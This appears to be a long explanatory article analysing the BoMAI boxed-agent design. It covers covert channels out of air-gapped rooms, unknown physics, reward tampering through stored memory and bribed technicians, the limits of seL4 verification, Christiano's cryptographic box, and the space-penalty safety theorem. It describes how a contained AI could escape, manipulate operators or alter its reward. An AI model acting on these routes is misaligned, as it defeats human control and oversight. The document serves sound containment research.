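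They might also try to reach the computer by radio. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) showed that small computers with no radio hardware can pick up radio signals, because the metal tracks on their circuit boards act as crude antennas. All 14 devices tested responded to signals between 300 and 1,000 megahertz. In communication tests, one board received data over 20 metres at 1,000 bits per second, even without a clear line of sight. The attacker's software had to be running on the device already, and a Faraday cage blocks radio in both directions. But a computer's specification is a poor guide to what it can receive, which is another reason to concentrate on stopping the first message from getting out.

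### Leaks that researchers have measured

Computer security researchers have long studied leaks from air-gapped machines, which have no connection to an outside network. In a typical experiment, malicious software on the isolated machine makes some part of it heat up, hum, flicker or emit radio waves in a pattern that a nearby receiver decodes. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev did many of these experiments.

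In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) demonstrated a new leak that works by controlling the power supply to USB devices, and compared it with earlier leaks. The table below lists the rates from that paper, along with rates for indicator lights from *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (2026). The last column shows how long each leak would take to send 256 bits, enough for 32 characters of text or one long encryption key.

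| Source of the signal | Reported rate | Time to send 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from a processor | 1–8 bits per hour | 32–256 hours |
| USB power control | 0.2–1 bit per second | 4–21 minutes |
| Magnetic field of a processor, received by a phone | Up to 5 bits per second | 51 seconds or more |
| Loudspeakers | 10–166 bits per second | 1.5–26 seconds |
| Current in the mains wiring | 10 or 1,000 bits per second | 26 or 0.3 seconds |
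| Radio waves from USB data lines | 160–640 bits per second | 0.4–1.6 seconds |
| Lights on routers and hard drives | 1,000–4,000 bits per second | 0.06–0.3 seconds |

The fastest of these leaks is more than ten million times as fast as the slowest. The researchers measured them in favourable conditions, with their own software on the machine and a receiver that knew what to look for. When Choi and colleagues picked up their signal by radio, for example, the antenna was touching the USB cable. We can't infer from these rates what would get through two vacuums and two layers of concrete. Concrete stops the light from a hard drive, and a vacuum stops sound from a loudspeaker. Mains wiring is a problem only if the room has some, which depends on how the computer gets its power.

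In practice, attackers have usually crossed air gaps by simpler means. Guri (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, reports that the security company ESET listed more than 17 hacking campaigns designed to attack isolated networks, and gives many examples in which malicious software travelled on USB drives. The software could then copy documents onto the drive, for somebody to carry out later. BoMAI's room guards against this better than an ordinary secure office, provided someone searches the operator on the way in. The operator cannot reach a port, and nobody can carry a drive out until the episode is over.

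Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through an ordinary Faraday cage. In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) made a computer's processor alternate between heavy load and idling, which varied the current it drew and so the magnetic field around it. They calculated that a metal box with walls up to 3 millimetres thick would weaken fields below 50 hertz by at most 5 decibels, leaving more than half their strength. They then put a desktop computer in a Faraday cage and detected its signal from 1 metre away.

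At that distance, they could send about 1 bit per second, and up to a fifth of the bits arrived wrong on the worst of the three machines they tested. They reached 40 bits per second only within about 20 centimetres. They do not say whether the computers were in a cage for these speed tests. Using Shannon's formula, they calculated a theoretical maximum of 30 to 300 bits per second for desktop computers and servers, depending on the distance. Their simple transmitter fell well short of this, so a more sophisticated one might send data faster than they measured.

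Magnetic fields weaken quickly with distance, and this works in favour of a large room. The signal from the caged computer had about three times the power of the background noise at 1 metre. The strength of the field falls with the cube of the distance, so at 5 metres it would be 125 times weaker, and the signal's power would be about 15,600 times lower. With a band of 50 hertz and the same noise, Shannon's formula gives

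$$50 \times \log_2\left(1 + \frac{3}{15{,}600}\right) \approx 0.014 \text{ bits per second},$$

or about 50 bits an hour. This rough estimate is for an ordinary desktop computer. A bigger machine that drew more current would produce a stronger field, and a better sensor might pick up weaker signals.

A cage and 5 metres of distance would therefore leave a leak about as large as the one calculated earlier for the support. The designers could reduce it further. Guri and colleagues describe rooms lined with several layers of magnetic metal, which are expensive and weigh several tonnes, and commercial devices that generate fields hundreds of times as strong as a processor's. Such a device would mask the processor's magnetic field, as the noise generator masks vibrations. But Cohen and colleagues' appendix includes no magnetic shielding. The physics of slow magnetic fields has been known for well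 over a century, so designers can evidently overlook a channel even when it involves no new physics.

### Could the agent use physics that nobody knows?

In the forum discussion, one commenter accepted that the design was thorough from an engineering standpoint but still would not have trusted it with a superintelligent AI. The commenter argued that nobody can prove an event is physically impossible, only that it is impossible according to a particular model of physics. This distinction rarely matters, but a superintelligent AI might well understand physics better than the people who built its room. The commenter gave the example of the Alcubierre drive, a hypothetical device for travelling faster than light, which the AI could use to get out if it turned out to be possible.

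Cohen first replied that if people discovered a new way to send information, they could shut BoMAI down or change the room. Until then, he said, nobody outside could detect such a signal. The commenter pointed out that a signal can have effects even if nobody is listening to it, for instance by moving matter or disturbing another channel. Cohen agreed that his remark had been hasty.

Cohen's better reply was to ask how likely it is that the true laws of physics would let a person or computer with a fixed amount of energy and a fixed limit on power send information by some means not on his list. He thought this very unlikely for reasonable amounts of energy, so a proof that depended on the list would still be useful. The commenter had also warned against trying to outsmart a superintelligent AI, but Cohen said that relying on a proof of physical impossibility did not feel like doing that.

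The limit on energy rules out many exotic possibilities, presumably including the faster-than-light drive, but not all of them. A physicist listing carriers of information in 1850 would have left out radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz first produced deliberately in the 1880s. Yet radio waves take hardly any energy to produce. A spark from a woollen jumper gives off a burst of them, so an operator in a glass box could have made one using only their body and clothes.

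Physicists have since tested their theories at everyday energies far more thoroughly, so Cohen's confidence is reasonable. Even if an unknown carrier exists, BoMAI would have a reason to use it only if it could work out the new physics from the text that operators typed, get the operator or the computer to produce the signal, and benefit from it within the episode. A far-sighted agent would have more use for the same discovery, because it could wait years for the benefits.

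No experiment can show that a list of carriers is complete, so some of this risk will remain however well the builders work. But the designers can address the carriers they know about. They could also ask other physicists to look for omissions, put sensitive instruments around the finished room, and have someone inside try to get a message out.

### A theorem about programs does not apply to walls

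A different argument against containment comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no program can reliably determine whether an arbitrary AI program would harm people. If so, it may seem that no room could be secure either.

The argument shows by contradiction that no program can always correctly determine whether running a given program on a given input would cause harm. Suppose such a checker existed. For any harmless program $T$ and input $I$, we could write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ and then, if $T$ finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when $T$ finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any harmless program finishes on any given input. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs and inputs, and restricting the question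 to harmless programs does not make it any easier.

This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to inspect AI programs and run only the safe ones. Physical isolation does not require such inspection. A computer with no loudspeaker cannot play music through one, whatever program it runs. Similarly, if the room really does limit the operator to $X$ bits per episode, the limit holds for every message that any program could put on the screen, so nobody has to predict the message.

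By Rice's theorem, a related result, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. In a secure room, no program can send out more than $X$ bits during an episode, so a checker for that property could answer "no" every time and always be right. The theorem has no bearing on whether the room is in fact secure, which depends on concrete, vacuums and magnetic fields.

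Even for programs, the theorem rules out only a checker that works in every case. People can still prove things about a particular program, as the developers of BoMAI's formally verified operating system would have to do. But if an operator asked BoMAI for computer code, the wall would not help determine whether the code was safe to run outside, and the theorem would rule out a program that could always tell.

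## How could the computer itself defeat the isolation?

The argument about BoMAI's incentives treats a reward as final once the operator has entered it. But the reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, which outlasts the episode. Cohen and colleagues note that the rewards are set in silicon, "a famously mutable substrate". If the agent could trick the operator into starting an outside process that eventually changed the right memory cell, its reward for the episode might still go up.

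### A reward that someone could change later

In the earlier example, an episode has 10 timesteps and honest work earns 0.8 at each, for a total of 8. Suppose the agent does all its work honestly, but words its last message so that the operator might later tamper with the computer, or get someone else to do it. If this succeeds, the record will show a reward of 1 for every timestep, for a total of 10. If it fails, the record stays at 8. With a chance $p$ of success, the expected total is

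$$10p + 8(1-p) = 8 + 2p,$$

which is more than 8 for any $p$ above zero. A one-in-a-million chance is enough.

The agent lost 5.6 by luring the operator out early and 0.8 by sending a message through a leak. It loses nothing by this attempt if the operator gives the altered message the same mark. If the alteration lowers the mark by $c$, the attempt is worthwhile when $p > c/(2+c)$. This threshold is about 0.5% if the agent loses 0.01, and about 29% if it loses the whole 0.8 for that timestep.

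The walls can't prevent the tampering, because it happens after the door opens. Myopia doesn't prevent it either, because the agent is still maximising only this episode's reward but expects events after the episode to determine that reward. It would then have the usual reasons to seek power in the outside world, since power would make the tampering more likely to succeed.

The agent doesn't have to receive the extra reward to act this way. It plans with its world-model, so its actions depend on which quantity that model predicts. One world-model may treat the reward as the number the operator gives, and another as the number the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always been equal, and both models can have predicted every past reward equally well. Each update then multiplies their weights by the same factor, so a model that starts with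 three times the weight of the other still has three times the weight after a million episodes.

Experience therefore cannot determine which world-model the agent favours, so the starting weights must. Cohen and colleagues choose starting weights that penalise world-models for the memory they use within an episode, and argue that this penalty will probably favour the harmless one.

A hardware fault could shift weight toward the wrong world-model. Suppose the operator types "Excellent, full marks" and a fault changes the stored reward from 1 to 0.2. A world-model that predicts the operator's mark would have given 0.2 a very low probability. One that predicts the contents of the memory, and allows for faults, would have given it a higher probability and would gain weight. A single fault is weak evidence, since an operator's slip would explain it too. But the designers couldn't refute the second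 world-model by changing a stored reward themselves. The algorithm learns from the stored history, so their change would look like evidence that the reward is the number in memory.

Better protection for the memory would lower $p$, but if the attempt has no downside for the agent, it prefers to try whenever $p$ is above zero. Erasing the rewards after each episode would remove the target, but BoMAI needs its history to learn.

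The causal graph gives no warning of any of this. It correctly shows that nothing outside can change the number the operator enters. The stored record is a separate variable, which the agent's actions can reach after the door opens:

$$a_{(i,j)} \to \text{room}_i \to \text{outside world} \to \text{stored record of } r_{(i,j)}$$

Adding this path would make the graph more complete, but the graph still would not show which of the two variables the agent's world-model predicts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the "nice" properties of a causal diagram do not immediately guarantee that an agent in that situation behaves "nicely".

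### Keeping people and software away from the rewards

The design protects the computer while an episode is running. The computer is inside the concrete wall, out of the operator's reach, because an operator who could open the case might rewrite the rewards, and the agent would have a reason to ask for that. It also has no network connection, so nobody can alter its memory remotely.

The formally verified operating system guards against attacks through software. Each of BoMAI's actions is a string of text that the computer has to process before displaying it. Suppose the display program had a buffer overflow, a bug that lets badly formed input spill into neighbouring memory. The right string could then overwrite the stored rewards without help from the operator or anyone outside. The causal graph leaves out this path too, because in the graph actions affect rewards only through the room.

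For everything else, Cohen and colleagues' safety theorem, "like all results in computer science", assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. This assumption is usually harmless. A sorting program, for example, has nothing to gain from tampering. But BoMAI might, because an agent whose world-model predicts the stored number has a reason to make the assumption false. The assumption is therefore safest when the agent's world-model is already harmless.

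The assumption is also hardest to guarantee between episodes, when the door is open and anyone who enters can bring tools. Guards, seals and cameras would help, but a departing operator can talk to the guards, who are themselves part of the outside world.

### What a verified operating system guarantees

The best-known formally verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. According to seL4's account, its proofs show that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification describes, and they rule out buffer overflows within the kernel. In some versions, the proofs also cover the machine code that runs on the processor. The developers finished the main proof in 2009, and in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a violation of it in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code.

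Integrity matters most for BoMAI. It means that one program cannot change another's data without permission. If the display software and the stored rewards were in separate compartments, a bug in the display software could not alter the rewards. But the strength of this guarantee depends on the processor, according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*. The last column of the table covers confidentiality, which means that one program cannot obtain another's data without permission.

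| Processor (example board) | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Arm (Jetson TX2) | Proved | In progress | In progress |
| 64-bit x86, as in most PCs and servers | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |

The two fully proved configurations are for small development boards. Any practical approximation of BoMAI would presumably need far more computing power, probably from graphics processors or similar accelerators. These devices usually read and write memory directly, without going through the main processor. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs require that such devices be absent or behave properly, and their drivers must be verified separately. Some hardware can restrict which memory a device can reach, but none of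 seL4's verified configurations covers it.

The same document lists other assumptions. Two concern code outside the proof: about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Another is that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. The verified operating system therefore cannot remove the need for Cohen and colleagues' assumption about tampering, which now applies to the hardware beneath it. seL4's developers acknowledge this limit and give the example of a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory, after which the proof's predictions no longer apply.

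Even in verified configurations, seL4's developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the parts that depend on assumptions about hardware. Security researchers have also known since 2014 that a program can flip bits in some memory chips just by repeatedly reading nearby rows, an effect called Rowhammer. The program never writes to the cells that change, so data can be corrupted even if the operating system enforces its access rules perfectly.

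BoMAI would struggle to exploit this because its only actions are strings of text, and it does not choose how the computer carries out its calculations. An agent that could run its own code would have many more ways to affect the hardware.

### Why timing matters less here

The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover timing channels. A program can change how fast another one runs by filling the processor's caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. The first program can use this to send a message if the second measures its own speed, so this is one of Lampson's covert channels.

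*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an attempt to prove that the seL4 kernel closes timing channels between programs. Before switching programs, the kernel has to clear any parts of the processor it cannot divide between them, then wait until a fixed time so that the next program cannot tell how long the clearing took. In earlier tests, an x86 processor and two Arm platforms lacked some of the necessary instructions, so some timing channels could not be closed. Sison's group and ETH Zürich have since obtained the missing features on a RISC-V research platform, but the proof is still unfinished.

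This gap does little harm to BoMAI. seL4's assumption about side channels applies only to confidentiality, so a timing leak would not break the integrity proof that protects the stored rewards. A disconnected computer that runs only BoMAI also has no second program to receive the message. The gap would matter more in the variant with two debaters if both ran on one processor, because they could exchange messages that the judge never saw. But their opposed rewards would give them little reason to cooperate.

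### Circuits that used the laboratory around them

A proof about a computer describes an abstract machine, in which memory cells hold a 0 or a 1 and wires carry signals between parts. Real components also heat up, pick up interference and affect their neighbours. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which an automated search used properties like these without anyone intending it.

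The aim was to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Layzell used 10 transistors joined by a grid of programmable switches. A genetic algorithm generated switch settings, tested each resulting circuit on the physical board, and combined the best settings to produce new ones. Early circuits were very unlikely to oscillate, so he also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise.

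Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and these signals were stable enough to pass for oscillation during each 2-millisecond test. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as an aerial, connected through a switch that was supposedly open.

Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways:

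- Some circuits in earlier experiments worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used the measuring instrument as part of the circuit.
- Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reset the switches, whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if it set the switches in the original order.
- Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

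Layzell's list of parts included no aerial, and nothing in the search referred to radio; the search kept whatever raised the score. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of search could exploit any physical property that influences the circuit. This is a good reason to distrust a safety argument that considers only a machine's official inputs and outputs. The designers of a sealed room would do better to consider what each component could respond to or emit.

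The experiment is much weaker evidence that BoMAI's computer would become a radio. Layzell's search could rewire physical components, and it got an immediate score for every attempt. He also deliberately dropped the usual engineering rules that keep circuits predictable. BoMAI cannot rewire anything, and it runs on digital hardware built to suppress the analogue effects that his circuits used.

Another difference is that BoMAI compares plans inside its world-model, so it can exploit a physical effect on purpose only if the world-model includes that effect. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation is a poor place to discover new sensors, because its programmer has to specify in advance how the device and its surroundings can interact. One of their successful oscillators failed to oscillate in simulation, even when the simulation included the expected stray electrical effects. BoMAI learns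 its world-model from experience, so it is not limited to what a programmer thought of, but it would have to find evidence of an unknown effect in the text and rewards that the operator enters.

The circuits also only received signals, whereas BoMAI would have to send one.

### Power, heat and air

In the forum discussion of BoMAI, the commenter who worried about unknown physics also objected that the room needs equipment to power the computer, remove heat, and supply the operator with air. The connection to any equipment outside the room is a path for information, and any equipment inside has to fit within the vacuum layers.

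Cohen replied that the power supply, like the computer, is in the inner concrete wall. He argued that a computer can move matter only inside itself, so it can signal only with sound and light, which the outer vacuum and the Faraday cage would block. The designers could also cap its power draw, which would limit the strength of its signals and therefore how much noise they need to hide them.

This is feasible for a small computer. One that draws 1 kilowatt for a ten-hour episode needs 10 kilowatt-hours, about the capacity of a home battery. All that energy becomes heat, but 10 tonnes of concrete could absorb it while warming by about 4°C. The operator gives off about a tenth as much heat, enough to melt 11 kilograms of the ice that Cohen suggested putting on the floor.

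A sealed room can also hold enough air for one person to work in it for a full working day. A seated person breathes out roughly 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour, so ten hours in a sealed space of 40 cubic metres would bring the concentration to just under 0.5%, a common limit for exposure over a working day.

A large computer drawing 100 kilowatts would need a 1,000 kilowatt-hour battery, and it would warm the same concrete by about 400°C if the concrete absorbed all the heat. The designers would need far more concrete, much shorter episodes, or pipes and cables through the walls. A cable from outside would bring back the leak through the mains wiring.

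Cohen's limit on energy is less reassuring even for the small computer, because it uses ten times as much energy as an operator at rest and might need ten times as much noise to hide its signals. His reply also overlooks slow magnetic fields.

BoMAI cannot deliberately vary its computer's power use, since its actions are only text. But the workload may depend on what the operator types, so somebody measuring the power could learn something about events in the room. The designers could prevent this by making the computer draw constant power whatever it is calculating. This is the same idea as making seL4 wait until a fixed time before it switches programs.

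### Encryption in place of walls

Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposed a different kind of box, which would let information leave the computer but make it unreadable. Christiano imagined building an unfriendly AI, confining it, and asking it to produce a friendly one. He optimistically assumed that researchers already had an automatic test that could certify some AI systems as friendly.

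His box uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, the computer can take two encrypted numbers and produce their encrypted sum. Cryptographers had not found a scheme that allowed arbitrary calculations until 2009.

Someone encrypts the AI's program together with an "arbiter" that runs the friendliness test, and an ordinary computer runs both in encrypted form. If the AI gives the arbiter the code of another AI that passes the test, the arbiter deletes the original AI, puts the friendly one in its place, and lets it send one message out. Until then, anyone watching the computer sees only encrypted data.

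Strong encryption would also protect against many of the side channels that are a problem for a physically isolated room. If the computer's hum or power use revealed what the AI was doing, somebody without the key could use it to tell one encrypted program from another. A secure encryption scheme makes that infeasible, so the hum and power use carry no usable information about the AI.

The design still depends on some of its hardware. The computer that encrypts the AI needs good random numbers and has to keep the decryption key secret. Anyone with the key could decrypt the AI's messages before the AI passed the test. Christiano hoped that cryptographers would eventually find a way to destroy the full key and keep a restricted one that could decrypt only an approved result. The computer that runs the AI doesn't have to keep secrets, but it has to calculate correctly, because encryption alone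 doesn't reveal whether a fault or an intruder has altered the arbiter.

He also wrote in the comments that he could be sure the AI was not using quantum computing, because he would be running it on a classical machine. Bird and Layzell's circuits are a reason to be careful with such assumptions, although picking up a radio signal is a long way from quantum computing.

Another commenter doubted that anyone should rely on cryptography to hold a superintelligence, because people eventually break most encryption schemes. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a later forum post, describes a project that aims to avoid this weakness by using encryption that no amount of computing power can break. However, the schemes it considers work only on quantum computers, so reducing the box's dependence on unproved mathematics would make it more dependent on exotic hardware.

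Christiano's cryptographic box could not replace BoMAI's room, because encryption cannot limit the text's influence once the operator has read it. Christiano avoids this problem by letting nobody read the output until an arbiter approves it, but the arbiter would need an automatic test for friendliness, which nobody has. One participant in the BoMAI discussion suggested using both, with the box around the AI to ensure that text was its only output. That could greatly reduce the risk from the computer's heat, power use and magnetic fields, while the room contained the operator.

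Encrypting the stored rewards would not make them safe. Christiano's scheme uses a public key, which lets anyone encrypt data but not decrypt it. Someone who reached the memory could replace the real rewards with ten encrypted rewards of 1, without being able to read the originals. The designers could require a digital signature on every reward, but then they would have to keep the signing key away from anyone the operator might talk to.

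## Will the agent learn that outside events cannot affect its reward?

Even in a perfectly sealed room, BoMAI has a motive to interfere with the outside world unless its learned world-model predicts that doing so would not increase its reward. It may not learn such a model from experience, as the stored-rewards example illustrates.

Suppose BoMAI has only written honest research proposals. A world-model that predicts the operator's mark and one that predicts the number in memory will both predict 0.8 for another honest proposal. If the proposal includes a bribe for the technician who looks after the computer, the first model still predicts 0.8 but the second predicts 1. An agent that plans with the second model will offer the bribe at the next opportunity.

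Experience can make BoMAI's predictions accurate for the actions it takes (its "on-policy" predictions). But its safety also depends on its predictions for actions it never takes, and those depend on the starting weights.

### When BoMAI acts and when a mentor does

BoMAI plans each episode with only its most heavily weighted world-model, whereas many Bayesian agents use a weighted average of all their models' predictions.

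An agent that always follows its best plan may never discover a better one, so it sometimes has to explore. Many reinforcement learning agents do this by trying actions at random or by seeking out whatever they know least about. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen said that the cleverer exploration rules he had considered were unsafe, because an insatiably curious agent would eventually try killing everyone in case that was a "weird cheat code".

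BoMAI instead hands whole episodes over to a human mentor, who chooses the actions while the operator responds as usual. BoMAI keeps a second set of weighted hypotheses about how the mentor chooses. The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is

$$p_{\text{exp}} = \min\{1,\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designers set. The information gain measures how much an episode changes BoMAI's weights. If $w$ is the weight of a particular world-model paired with a particular hypothesis about the mentor, and $w'$ is its weight after the episode, the gain is the sum of $w' \log(w'/w)$ over all such pairs. BoMAI calculates the average gain it expects from an episode with the mentor in control.

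For example, suppose that two world-models have equal weight and make incompatible predictions about how the operator will respond to the mentor. One exploratory episode would rule out one of them, so the expected information gain is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With $\eta = 0.5$, the mentor takes over with a probability of about 35%. If the weights are already 0.99 and 0.01, the expected gain is about 0.056 and the probability is about 3%. If the two models make the same predictions for everything the mentor might do, the expected gain is zero, even if they disagree about what would happen if the technician were bribed.

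### What BoMAI learns in the long run

Cohen and colleagues' theorems about BoMAI all assume that its hypotheses include, from the start, the true world-model and the mentor's true way of choosing actions. Satisfying this assumption requires an enormous collection of hypotheses, such as every computable one, so no real computer could run BoMAI.

The limited-exploration theorem concerns how often BoMAI needs the mentor. If $p_i$ is the probability of exploring in episode $i$, then

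$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_i^2\right] < \infty.$$

BoMAI begins with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. In each episode, it expects to learn at least the probability of exploring multiplied by the information gain from exploring. That probability is at most $\eta$ times the information gain, so the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities is finite.

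Under the theorem, BoMAI may never stop needing the mentor altogether. Exploration probabilities of $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on would satisfy it, yet the expected number of exploratory episodes would grow without limit. The growth would be very slow, reaching only about 14 in the first million episodes. However, the proof's upper limit on the sum can be too large to be reassuring. It is $\eta$ times the entropy of the starting weights (a measure of the initial uncertainty), divided by the product of the starting weights of the two true hypotheses. With $\eta = 0.5$, an entropy of 20, and a weight of one in a million for each true hypothesis, the limit is 10 trillion.

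Two further theorems state that the selected world-model's predictions approach the true probabilities, both for episodes in which the mentor acts and for those in which BoMAI follows its own plan. These lead to the human-level intelligence theorem:

$$\liminf_{i \to \infty}\left[V_\mu^{\pi^B}(h_{<i}) - V_\mu^{\pi^h}(h_{<i})\right] \geq 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Here $V_\mu$ is the expected reward for an episode in the true environment $\mu$, $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's policy, $\pi^h$ is the mentor's, and $h_{<i}$ is everything that happened before episode $i$. For any margin, however small, BoMAI's expected reward falls below the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. This is because BoMAI picks the policy with the highest expected reward in its world-model, so the mentor's policy can't do better there. Once the model predicts the results of both policies correctly,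 BoMAI's policy must also be about as good as the mentor's, or better, in the true environment.

"Human-level" therefore means earning at least as much reward as this mentor would, so the standard is low if the mentor is poor. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than that, because people probably learn only a fraction of what they could from their observations. But the theorems do not cover the accuracy of BoMAI's predictions for plans that neither it nor the mentor would carry out.

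### A world-model with little room to think

Cohen and colleagues deal with those plans by favouring world-models in which the outside world is frozen during an episode. They represent each world-model as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine alternates between two phases, and some of its tapes work in only one of them.

| Tape | Purpose | During an episode | Between episodes |
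|---|---|---|---|
| Action tape | Supplies BoMAI's actions | In use | Moving it starts the next episode |
| Noise tape | Supplies random bits | In use | In use |
| Output tape | Records predicted observations and rewards | In use | Locked |
| Short work tape, $\ell$ cells long | Memory | In use | In use |
| Unlimited work tape | Memory | Locked | In use |

Each time the machine moves on to the next action, whatever it has just written on the output tape counts as its prediction for the previous action. Because the machine can use random bits, running it many times with the same actions gives a range of outcomes with different probabilities.

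The starting weight of a world-model is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and $\ell$ is the number of cells the model needs on the short tape. Needing 50 extra cells multiplies the weight by $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ when $\beta = 0.9$, and by $0.5^{50} \approx 10^{-15}$ when $\beta = 0.5$. Using memory on the unlimited tape does not lower the weight.

This penalty applies only once, so evidence can overcome it. Even at $\beta = 0.5$, a model with 50 extra cells would catch up after 50 episodes if it assigned twice as much probability as the smaller model to what happened in each one. But if the two models predict equally well, the larger one never catches up, so the penalty can permanently determine which one ranks higher.

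In their longer treatment, Cohen and colleagues close a loophole in this scheme. A Turing machine can also store information in its internal state, and doubling the number of possible states adds as much storage as one more cell of tape. They therefore define a model's space as $\ell + \log_2 S$, where $S$ is the number of states.

### Why predicting later tampering takes memory

To predict the operator's marks, a world-model has to track the room during the episode, but it can wait until the episode ends to model the rest of the world. It then has unlimited memory to compute what the operator does at home, how the world changes, and what the operator will know on returning. Since the room can be in only finitely many states, a short tape of some fixed length is enough for the computation during the episode.

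A model that includes the effect of later tampering in its reward predictions has more to simulate. It must write the altered reward before the episode ends, because the output tape locks at that point. To predict whether the bribe will work, it has to simulate the technician, and anyone who might stop the technician, while the unlimited tape is unavailable. This simulation has to fit on the short tape along with the simulation of the room. The model could run it before the episode, but would then have to store the results for every message BoMAI might send.

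This intuition underlies the Space Requirements Assumption, which depends on two definitions. A world-model is benign if its predicted rewards match some real-world quantity, such as the operator's mark, that does not depend on outside events caused by actions in the same episode. The match must hold for every possible sequence of actions, including those BoMAI never takes. Cohen and colleagues say that making such quantities mathematically precise would be an enormous project, and they rely only on the fact that it is possible in principle.

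A world-model is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy after a given episode if the probability it gives to any event over the entire future is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, as long as the agent follows its policy. This is extremely demanding, because even a model that makes the same slight error in every episode fails the test. Over infinitely many episodes, the errors would accumulate until an observer could easily tell the model's predictions from the truth.

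The assumption is that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, every world-model that is accurate in this sense but not benign uses more space than the true world-model $\mu$. This must hold with probability 1 for any starting episode. The difference in space could be as small as one cell.

### What the safety theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues first prove a lemma about memory:

$$\inf_{\pi}\ P_\mu^{\pi}\left[\,s_i \leq s_\mu \text{ in every episode from some point on}\,\right] \to 1 \quad \text{as } \beta \to 0.$$

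Here $s_i$ is the space used by the world-model BoMAI selects for episode $i$, $s_\mu$ is the space used by the true world-model, and $\pi$ is any way of choosing actions. According to the lemma, if the penalty is severe enough, BoMAI will probably reach a point after which it never selects a model that uses more space than the true one.

The proof treats all the models that use more space as a single combined model. If $\mu$ is true, the chance that this combined model ever gives the actual history 100 times as much probability as $\mu$ does is at most 1 in 100. The same limit applies to a gambler's chance of multiplying a stake by 100 in a fair game. So if $\mu$ starts with more than 100 times the combined weight of those models, there is at least a 99% chance that none of them ever has more weight than $\mu$. The designers can make this starting ratio as large as they like by choosing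 a small enough $\beta$.

The main result is the eventual benignity theorem:

$$P_\mu^{\pi^B}\left[\,\text{after some episode } i_0, \text{ every selected model is benign}\,\right] \to 1 \quad \text{as } \beta \to 0.$$

The selected world-model eventually becomes $\varepsilon$-accurate with probability 1. By the Space Requirements Assumption, any $\varepsilon$-accurate model that is not benign uses more space than $\mu$. By the lemma, BoMAI probably stops selecting models that use more space than $\mu$. If all three hold, every model it selects from some point on is benign.

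Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "probably asymptotically unambitious". "Asymptotically" means that the selected model is benign in every episode after some episode $i_0$, though the theorem doesn't give the size of $i_0$. "Probably" means that, for a given $\beta$, the chance of this happening may be less than 1, but the designers can bring it as close to 1 as they like by reducing $\beta$.

A safe value of $\beta$ could be very small. Suppose the program for the true world-model has a one-in-a-million share of the starting weight among models with the same length of tape. To give it a 100-to-1 advantage over all models with longer tapes, $\beta$ has to be about $10^{-8}$. Each extra cell then reduces a model's weight by a factor of 100 million. A model that gave twice as much probability to the events of every episode would need about 27 episodes to make up for each extra cell, and a detailed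 simulation of a person would need a great many cells. The true program's share is unknown, but it is presumably far smaller than one in a million.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai raised a similar difficulty about the draft under discussion, which penalised computing time instead of memory. BoMAI is useless if $\beta$ is too low and may be dangerous if it is too high, so the designers can't safely find the right value by trial and error. Cohen suggested fixing $\beta$ at a very low value, then gradually excluding the models that did the least computing until BoMAI performed at a human level. He thought this would be safe if dangerous models always took longer to run than their harmless counterparts by at least some constant factor, which is a stronger condition than simply being slower.

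### Evidence from ten simulated tasks

The safety theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. To show that people could test this assumption, Cohen and colleagues examined a simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, which listed programs that had learned simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft.

For each of 10 tasks, they picked the smallest neural network that performed above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and task size by the number of variables that describe the task's state. The number of variables ranged from 2 to 24, and the widths ranged from 8 to 1,600 and tended to be greater for larger tasks.

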